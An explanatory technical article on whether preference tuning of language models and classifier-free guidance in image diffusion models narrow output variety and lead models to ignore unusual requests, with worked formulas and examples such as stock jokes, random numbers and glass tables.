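# Do Preference Tuning and Guidance Make AI Models Default to Typical Outputs and Ignore Unusual Requests?

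## Two faults to tell apart: less variety and ignored requests

Generative AI models write text or draw pictures in response to a written prompt. After the main training of a language model, developers usually tune it towards answers that people rate highly. They run image models with a setting called guidance, which ties the picture more closely to the prompt. Both practices tend to improve the typical output, but they also tend to make outputs more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. Users also complain that these models sometimes produce the usual thing when the prompt plainly asks for something else. Evidence is needed to show whether the loss of variety causes models to ignore such requests.

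Take a table. Given a prompt such as "a table in a living room", which leaves the material open, an image model nearly always draws a wooden one. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, found this default in all four image models they tested. The prompt "a glass table" is a different test, and at least one of the four, LDM3.5L, passed it. *Default diversity* means how varied the outputs are when the prompt leaves a feature open. *Request compliance* means how often the output has a feature that the prompt explicitly asks for. Either can be high or low whatever the other is:

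| | High request compliance | Low request compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High default diversity** | "A table" gives wood, glass and metal; "a glass table" gives glass | "A table" gives wood, glass and metal; "a glass table" gives the same mixture |
| **Low default diversity** | "A table" gives wood; "a glass table" gives glass | "A table" gives wood; "a glass table" gives wood |

LDM3.5L's tables belong in the bottom left cell. The model drew birds with both open and closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but it struggled to draw closed wings when the prompt asked for them. Teotia and colleagues saw the same pattern with full refrigerators in a smaller model, Flow-Int. Beds plausibly show both faults at once, since all four models tended to add pillows even when the prompt asked for a bed "without pillows".

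### Distributions, sampling and temperature

For each prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce, and these probabilities form a distribution. Sampling means drawing one output at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can give different results on different tries.

Evidence that a model's outputs lack variety is not evidence that it ignores requests, or vice versa, because different prompts give different distributions of outputs. Suppose a model draws a glass table for 1% of "a table" prompts and 95% of "a glass table" prompts (the figures are invented). The second rate cannot be calculated from the first, so even a million pictures of "a table" would not show how often the model draws a glass table when asked for one.

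Default diversity and compliance can move in opposite directions. When Teotia and colleagues increased the guidance on Flow-Int, its default diversity fell but its compliance rose, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself show that a model is ignoring requests. The two faults could still have a common cause. If tuning multiplied the probability of wood by a large enough factor under every prompt, the model would produce wood even when asked for glass. Experiments are needed to determine whether tuning does this.

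Language models build their output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a number set by the user or the developer. At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1. Raising $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities of all tokens more even, whether or not the tokens make sense.

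Raising the temperature sometimes fails to restore variety because the gap between the model's scores for different tokens is too wide. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens are $e^{\text{gap}/T}$. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities and found gaps above 14 on some tasks. A gap of 14 makes the top token about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up at $T = 1$, and still about 1,100 times as likely at $T = 2$, the highest setting OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

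When the set of possible answers is small enough, a researcher can compute the model's distribution over them directly instead of sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for 18 lines of openly available models, using the prompt "Give me a random integer between 1 and N". The method separately measures whether a model follows the instruction at all and how evenly it spreads its answers. The first measure is the total probability that the model gives any valid number and then stops. The second is the distance between the distribution over those numbers and a perfectly even one, where 0 is even and values near 1 mean that almost all the probability is on one number.

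In all 15 model lines where Ansari could compare a model before and after tuning, tuning made the spread of answers less even. For Google's gemma-3-4b, the distance from an even spread over numbers up to 30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966. When the opening of its reply was supplied, the tuned model put practically all its probability on 17. Any single 17 is a valid answer, so the fault is visible only across many replies.

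### From pretraining to a finished model

"Tuning" covers several stages, and any of them could alter the distribution of a model's outputs. Before tuning, the developer pretrains a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

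Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on example responses to instructions, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning uses comparisons between whole responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and the developer trains a reward model to predict which they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. The newest stage that Lambert describes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

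Developers combine these stages in different orders. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 share pretraining, two further rounds that extend it, and SFT on reasoning examples. Instruct then goes through a second SFT, DPO and RLVR, while Think goes through its own DPO and RLVR. Comparing a base model with the finished product therefore shows that the outputs narrowed, but not which stage narrowed them.

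### How a diffusion model draws

Most current image models use diffusion or a close relative of it. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, from a light speckle to complete static, and trains a network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise and the program removes part of it, often over dozens of steps. The starting static is random, so the same prompt can produce different tables. Low default diversity means that nearly all starting points lead to a wooden table. Guidance (in full, classifier-free guidance) pushes each step further in the direction of the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

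### Jokes, random numbers and rhymes

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. One network made images and a second was trained to tell them from real ones, so the first could succeed by repeating a few convincing images and never producing the other kinds (the "modes") found in its training data. Around 2022, users of OpenAI's tuned language models borrowed the term for a milder problem, in which some outputs became rare but not necessarily impossible.

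Users' first explanation was partly mistaken. Many blamed RLHF for the sameness of text-davinci-002's outputs, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples instead. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post written after the correction, found more collapse in that model than under RLHF. The correction left the cause uncertain but did not cast doubt on the sameness users had seen. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) still called the loss of diversity "a well-known anecdotal observation" when it set out to measure the effect stage by stage.

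Jokes are the most familiar example of low default diversity. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were the same 25, and one about an award-winning scarecrow appeared 140 times. The repetition has continued since that version of ChatGPT. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints a sample of ten jokes from an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and two jokes account for seven of them. When Jentzsch and Kersting named a topic, such as cats or machine learning, ChatGPT did produce jokes on that topic, though most were weaker and used the same question-and-answer format. They tried only a few topics, so this suggests that ChatGPT can follow such requests but doesn't show how reliably it does.

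A model can follow an instruction and still give little variety. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. They also asked it to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It gave 1 every time. This obeyed the ban, which a single answer can do, but not the request for a mixture, which only a series of answers can satisfy.

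Among the anecdotes, those about rhyme come closest to plain disobedience. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern.net, lists models' failure to write unrhymed verse among the side effects of preference tuning. A comment under the forum post on RLHF describes ChatGPT rhyming while claiming that it wasn't. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) wanted poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who did not write in rhymed four-line stanzas. When they pointed out the rhymes and stanzas to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked for neither, the models usually produced both again. The paper gives no count for that exchange, so this evidence is also anecdotal.

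Poetry also provides evidence against the idea that models generally ignore instructions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) collected 5,700 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms. About 90% of the poems contained a rhyme, compared with 65% of a human sample, and one request for a limerick produced five rhymed quatrains. Yet when asked for a sestina, a rare form with strict rules, both models typically wrote the required 39 lines.

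For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 tuned models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Each also rhymed thousands of distinct words somewhere in its output, so it was capable of more variety than it usually showed. This is very strong evidence of narrow habits, but it doesn't show that the models ignored requests, because the study did not check whether the poems kept to the form requested in the prompt.

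### When a failed request is not an ignored one

If a model draws a wooden table when the prompt asks for a glass one, it may be unable to draw glass tables. In the study by Teotia and colleagues, Flow-Int struggled with convertible cars while the larger models drew them well, so lack of skill is the more likely explanation there. A tester can check whether a model can draw the missing feature by rewording the prompt, generating many more samples, or using a prompt that doesn't specify the feature. LDM3.5L draws birds with closed wings when the prompt leaves the wing position open, so it has the skill, and the fault lies in how it turns the prompt into a picture. If the same model fails just as often before tuning, tuning is not the cause.

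The text cases are harder to sort. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 Curie, an older model, came much closer to Whitman's style than GPT-4 did. An automatic classifier distinguished Curie's poems from Whitman's with 61.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4's with 100% accuracy. Sawicki and colleagues showed that a weaker model could approach the style after special training, but not that GPT-4 could do so from a prompt. However, GPT-4 could recite several of Whitman's poems almost word for word, so it was able to produce unrhymed lines.

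Whether a model can generate good random numbers seems to depend on the model. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently strong models generate fairly good ones when they use tools or work through a random-number algorithm. But working through an algorithm barely helped GPT-4o in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

A safety refusal differs from both faults. A chatbot that declines to write a poem has not reverted to its usual style, and a tester who scores the refusal as a failed request will overstate the fault. Dropping refusals, as Matthews and Hamilton did, is reasonable in a study of vocabulary, but in a study of compliance it would hide how often people fail to get what they asked for. It is better to count refusals separately and to test with requests that no safety rule has reason to block, such as one for a glass table.

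The prompt can also leave unclear what counts as compliance. People could fairly disagree about whether a picture of a glass top on wooden legs shows "a glass table". "In the style of Walt Whitman" only implies that the poem should not rhyme, so a rhymed reply to it is weaker evidence of an ignored request than a rhymed reply to "do not rhyme". Walsh and colleagues found that both GPT models often answered a request for a limerick with several in a row, each of a proper length. Testers have to decide whether that counts as compliance before they look at the outputs.

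## What preference tuning does to a model's distribution

If a developer tuned a model only to maximise reward, the model would eventually give a single answer to each prompt. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a language model that maximises the score gives the first every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already called this collapse unavoidable under plain reward maximisation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model counteracts the collapse.

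### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the usual objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives it. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score of the tuned model's answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the tuned model's answers. This average is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the reference more heavily.

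A little algebra gives the best possible $\pi$. Both terms fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Training cannot change the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

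$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum. The effect on variety is easier to see by comparing two answers, because $Z(x)$ then cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers earn equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the tuned model keeps the reference model's odds at any value of $\beta$. If the SFT model tells one joke fifteen times as often as another with the same reward, the tuned model does too. If the rewards differ, tuning multiplies the odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ is usually small, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1.

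Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. An 80/20 split among raters therefore gives a reward gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by $\beta=0.1$ raises this to 13.9. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if the reference model gave both answers equally often, the tuned model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Jang, Kim and Lee measured gaps of about this size, above 14, in GPT-4o, though their tests do not show where those gaps came from.

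Slocum and colleagues expect the same to happen with synonyms between which people have no strong preference. Whether it does depends heavily on $\beta$. If raters split 52/48, the optimal model uses the favourite 69% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.97% at $\beta=0.01$. Some of this sharpening may be desirable. Raters disagreed about 37% of the time in the dataset used by Slocum and colleagues, who note that much of this is probably random error. If the dissenting 20% simply misjudged the answers, it is better for the model to ignore them.

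Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, even though the penalty resists the reward, because a single setting, $\beta$, controls both of its effects. The penalty draws the model towards answers that are likely under the reference model, and it also rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move further from the reference model therefore also weakens the incentive to spread probability.

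### Does the objective aim at a single peak?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal distribution has a single peak, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce a narrow model. They consider a model varied if it gives all high-reward answers a high probability.

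The optimum fails this test when the penalty is weak and the rewards vary. At $\beta=0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. The $\beta$ values from different papers are hard to compare, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. To know how sharp a training run's target was, a tester needs both $\beta$ and the typical gap between rewards.

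The optimum can also fail when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they often do in RLVR. A correct answer that was rare in the reference model then stays just as rare relative to a common correct one, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the tuned model inherits the reference model's peak. Such imbalances are common between whole answers. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the answer grows, and two long answers can have very unequal probabilities without differing much in content.

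A rare answer can still become more likely than a common one if its reward is higher. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to give an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1.0. Their formula predicts that the two answers are equally likely after tuning at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the higher-reward answer did become the more likely one as $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.10. A small $\beta$ therefore narrows the distribution, but it can do so in favour of the unusual answer.

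Some researchers had blamed the direction of the KL divergence. The standard form averages over the tuned model's answers and is thought to favor a single peak, while the reversed form averages over the reference model's answers and is thought to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues found that either form can have an optimum with one peak or several, depending mainly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Xiao and colleagues showed that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove the reference model's bias.

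In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Because an exponential is never zero, every answer that has some probability in the reference model keeps some after tuning. This is mathematically correct, but the remaining probability could be as small as one in $10^{43}$, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero. The two papers define "collapse" differently. The stricter test of GX-Chen and colleagues is more useful for measuring coverage, because someone who draws a thousand answers will almost certainly not see one that rare.

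### Training can narrow a model further than its optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result their formula does not fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce either "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. Under their formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original odds of 1 versus 2, but a run that settled on 2 would have reversed them.

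Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the route training takes. Expected return is the average reward, the first term of $J$. In an idealised model of training on this term alone, they find that the log-odds between two outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

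where $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. An outcome's probability multiplies its own push, so common outcomes gain faster.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers "1" 30% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 50%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The training update for each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for "1" and 0.10 for "2". The probability of "1" therefore rises more than that of "2", although both earn the same reward, and the wider gap makes the next update more unequal.

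Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even between outcomes with equal rewards. But under their equation, the odds don't change if every outcome earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. In the example, the odds drift only while the model still makes mistakes, and the drift weakens as the mistakes disappear.

They also write that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". That understates the penalty's effect in principle, because any positive $\beta$ changes the optimum to $\pi^*$, which keeps the reference odds between equally rewarded answers. With exact updates and enough time, training would undo the drift. Actual training uses small samples and stops early, so a weak penalty may not undo the drift before training ends. This plausibly explains the runs that collapsed onto one number. Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO, a widely used training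 algorithm, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. The trained program put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for varied choices. Their proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's probability.

### Typicality bias in the ratings

So far the rewards have been neutral between familiar and unfamiliar answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method for restoring variety, argue that human ratings are not neutral. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They express this typicality bias as an extra term in the reward:

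$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\epsilon(x)$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for typicality, since a model trained on a lot of text gives familiar wording a high probability.

Putting this reward into the optimum turns $e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$ into $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels. The result is

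$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ exceeds 1, and equally good answers no longer keep the odds they had under the reference model. With $\gamma=3$, two such answers that started at 60% and 40% get weights of $0.6^3=0.216$ and $0.4^3=0.064$, or about 77% and 23% after normalization. This is like lowering the temperature to one third, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

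To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the answer more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

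They looked for the same tendency in four more preference datasets, using five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons did not hold correctness fixed and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

The estimates of $\alpha$ do not give a value for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using 0.57 directly in the formula with $\beta=0.1$ would therefore wrongly give $\gamma=6.7$. If every answer were 100 tokens long, the equivalent $\alpha$ for whole answers would be 0.0057, and $\gamma$ would be 1.06 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.57 at $\beta=0.01$. The derivation also assumes that the model defining typicality is the model in the penalty. If raters prefer answers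 that are typical of the base model while the penalty refers to the SFT model, tuning still favors typical answers, but the two factors do not combine into a single power.

It is also unclear whether the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so raters who mark it down may be judging quality. If the preference is a bias, more data will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would reproduce their preference for conventional text.

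Some reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores with how probable a text was under one language model relative to a panel of models, and the results implicated the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Because this measure subtracts the panel's average, it leaves out the typicality that all the models share, so it does not test the bias Zhang and colleagues describe. Where developers use language models as raters, narrower models might also become more conventional judges, creating a spiral. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign of this. Tuning made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly they favoured predictable writing when judging.

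### When narrowing becomes disobedience

The optimum applies to each prompt separately, so the same $\gamma$ can make default outputs less diverse and help the model follow requests. The invented model draws a glass table for 1% of "a table" prompts and 95% of "a glass table" prompts. If tuning raises its probabilities to the power 3, the share of glass tables falls to about one in a million for "a table" and rises to 99.99% for "a glass table".

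The danger lies in requests that the reference model usually fails. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that it obeys an unusual request 30% of the time, and treat obeying and ignoring the request as two single answers. With $\gamma=3$ and no reward for obeying, compliance falls to about 7%. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage in true reward that an obedient answer has over a disobedient one. Obeying becomes more likely than not only if

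$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}>3\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx2.54$$

Without the typicality bias, the threshold would be $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. The bias triples the reward needed, measured in units of $\beta$.

Real answers come in many versions, and the power applies to each version separately. If the compliant 30% is split evenly among three answers while the noncompliant 70% is a single answer, the threshold rises from 2.54 to 4.74. If the compliant 30% is a single answer and the noncompliant 70% is split evenly among seven, compliance rises to 79% even with no reward advantage. A request is therefore most likely to be ignored when it opposes a habit of giving one fixed response, such as a stock joke.

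Since $\gamma\beta=\alpha+\beta$, the condition for the two-answer case can also take the form $\Delta>(\alpha+\beta)\ln(7/3)$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the distribution narrower, yet it also slightly lowers the reward that obedience needs. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, compliance in the illustration would be:

| Reward advantage for obeying ($\Delta$) | $\beta=0.1$ ($\gamma=3$) | $\beta=0.01$ ($\gamma=21$) |
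|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 99.9995% |

The model with the narrower distribution follows unusual requests almost always or almost never, depending on the reward. In this account, narrowing makes the model ignore these requests only when the reward for compliance is too small to outweigh the reference model's tendency toward typical outputs and the raters' preference for them.

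## What guidance does to the range of images

Guidance amplifies the prompt's effect on each step of image generation, which narrows the range of images a model produces without retraining the model. The mathematics closely resembles that of preference tuning, with fit to the prompt in place of the reward. Stronger guidance therefore tends to make images match the prompt more closely and vary less.

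### The formula and its target

Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer deletes the caption from a random fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. When drawing, the program replaces the network's ordinary estimate with

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x,c)+s\,\big[\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)\big]$$

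Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon(x,c)$ is the noise estimate with the prompt and $\epsilon(x)$ is the estimate without it. At $s=0$ the program does plain conditional sampling. Many programs take $w=1+s$ as the setting instead of $s$, but Ho and Salimans used $w$ to mean $s$, so a tester should check which convention a reported scale follows.

Apart from a negative factor, the noise estimate is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, which researchers call the score. It points towards more probable pictures. Adding scores amounts to adding log-probabilities, so the guided estimate is the score of a new distribution, the tilted distribution:

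$$p_s(x|c)\;\propto\;p(x|c)^{1+s}\,p(x)^{-s}\;=\;p(x|c)\left(\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\right)^{s}$$

The ratio in the last expression is how many times more likely a picture becomes when the prompt is given. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(c|x)$, the probability that a given picture belongs to the prompt. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are characteristic of the prompt. These can differ from pictures that are common overall, because dividing by $p(x)$ penalizes anything the model would often draw without a prompt. Typicality bias in preference tuning instead adds probability to outputs that were already probable.

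The tilted distribution has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning, with the conditional model $p(x|c)$ as the reference, $\log p(c|x)$ as the reward, and $s$ in place of $1/\beta$.

### A glass table with guidance

Suppose a model can draw only three pictures: a glass table in a showroom, a glass table in an odd setting, and a wooden table. The first two match the prompt "a glass table". The probabilities below are invented.

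| | No prompt | Prompt, $s=0$ | Ratio | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom glass table | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.994 |
| Glass table in an odd setting | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Wooden table | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |

At $s=1$ the three weights are $0.5^2/0.05=5$, $0.2^2/0.04=1$ and $0.3^2/0.91\approx0.099$. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. Compliance rises from 70% to 98%, and the odds of the showroom version over the unusual one double from 2.5 to 5.

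Each further unit of $s$ doubles those odds. At $s=6$ ($w=7$), the standard setting for Stable Diffusion 3, the odds reach 160 to 1. Compliance was already nearly complete after the first unit, so the later units mainly reduce variety among tables that already match the prompt.

Guidance increases the showroom table's advantage because its ratio is twice the odd version's; being more common under the prompt is not enough. If, without a prompt, the model drew the odd version only 1% of the time and the wooden table 94%, the odd version's ratio would be 20, and guidance at $s=1$ would cut the showroom table's advantage from 2.5 to 1.25.

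Guidance could also make a model less likely to follow a prompt. Suppose that the prompt "a bed without pillows" made pictures with pillows ten times as likely as with no prompt, because it contains the word "pillows", and made pictures without pillows only five times as likely. Each one-unit increase in $s$ would then double the odds of pillows. A tester can check for this by raising the guidance and seeing whether compliance falls. Teotia and colleagues varied the guidance of only one model, and its compliance rose with more guidance.

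### Why samplers miss the target

Even with a perfect network, a real program does not draw exactly from the tilted distribution of clean pictures, because it applies the guidance formula to noisy pictures. Tilting a noisy distribution gives a different result from adding noise to a tilted one.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculated the error in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Each "picture" is a single number from a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. At $w=7$ the tilted distribution has variance 0.25. DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, gives a variance of about 0.15, while DDIM, which adds no randomness after the start, gives about 0.016. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance but not with it, so anyone comparing the variety of two guided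 models should use the same sampler for both.

The error does not always make the output narrower. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) show a one-dimensional case in which the sampler keeps some probability on a mode that the tilted distribution removes.

The formula still seems to predict the direction of the change. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) call it a misconception that guidance samples from the tilted distribution. But in their experiments on simple data, guidance moved samples away from the boundary between two classes and towards examples that clearly belonged to one. The formula also favours such examples, because their ratio is high. The percentages in the glass-table calculation are best read as an illustration of the mechanism, since a real sampler's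 percentages could be much higher or lower.

### When the variety disappears

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) traced how images lose variety during generation. They assumed that the valid images for a prompt form several bell-shaped clusters, or modes, and that images generated without a prompt form only one. Under these assumptions, generation has three stages.

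1. **Direction shift.** At first the noise hides everything except the average of the valid pictures, weighted by how common each mode is. The network's predictions pull every unfinished picture towards that average. Guidance strengthens the pull and moves its target further out.
2. **Mode separation.** As the noise clears, each unfinished picture commits to one mode. For a mixture of two modes, Jin and colleagues proved that the weaker one keeps a region of its own, and that any picture inside this region stays with the weaker mode however strong the guidance.
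3. **Concentration.** Once a picture has settled into a mode, guidance pulls it closer to the centre. Pictures of the same kind lose differences in pose or texture.

The weaker mode loses most of its pictures because of the first stage, although the loss becomes visible only in the second. By the time the modes separate, guidance has already moved most unfinished pictures to positions that lead to the stronger mode. If the glass table in an odd setting were the weaker mode, the model could still draw it, but few starting points would lead to it.

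Jin and colleagues tested the theory on an image model by varying when guidance was strong. With the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance throughout, or only early on, produced mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colours. To test the last stage, they made small changes to partly generated images and then finished generating them. The finished images differed from one another by a mean squared error of 0.0025 under strong late guidance and 0.0103 under weak late guidance. Both tests agree with the theory, but their results come from individual prompts.

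Their broader measurements fit this pattern less well. With ten drawing steps and constant guidance, their diversity score rose from 1.066 at $w=3$ to 1.105 at $w=7$, then fell to 1.081 at $w=9$. From $w=3$ to $w=9$, colour saturation roughly doubled, from 0.283 to 0.574, and the pictures became less like real photographs on a standard measure. Some of the measured diversity may therefore have been damage to the pictures.

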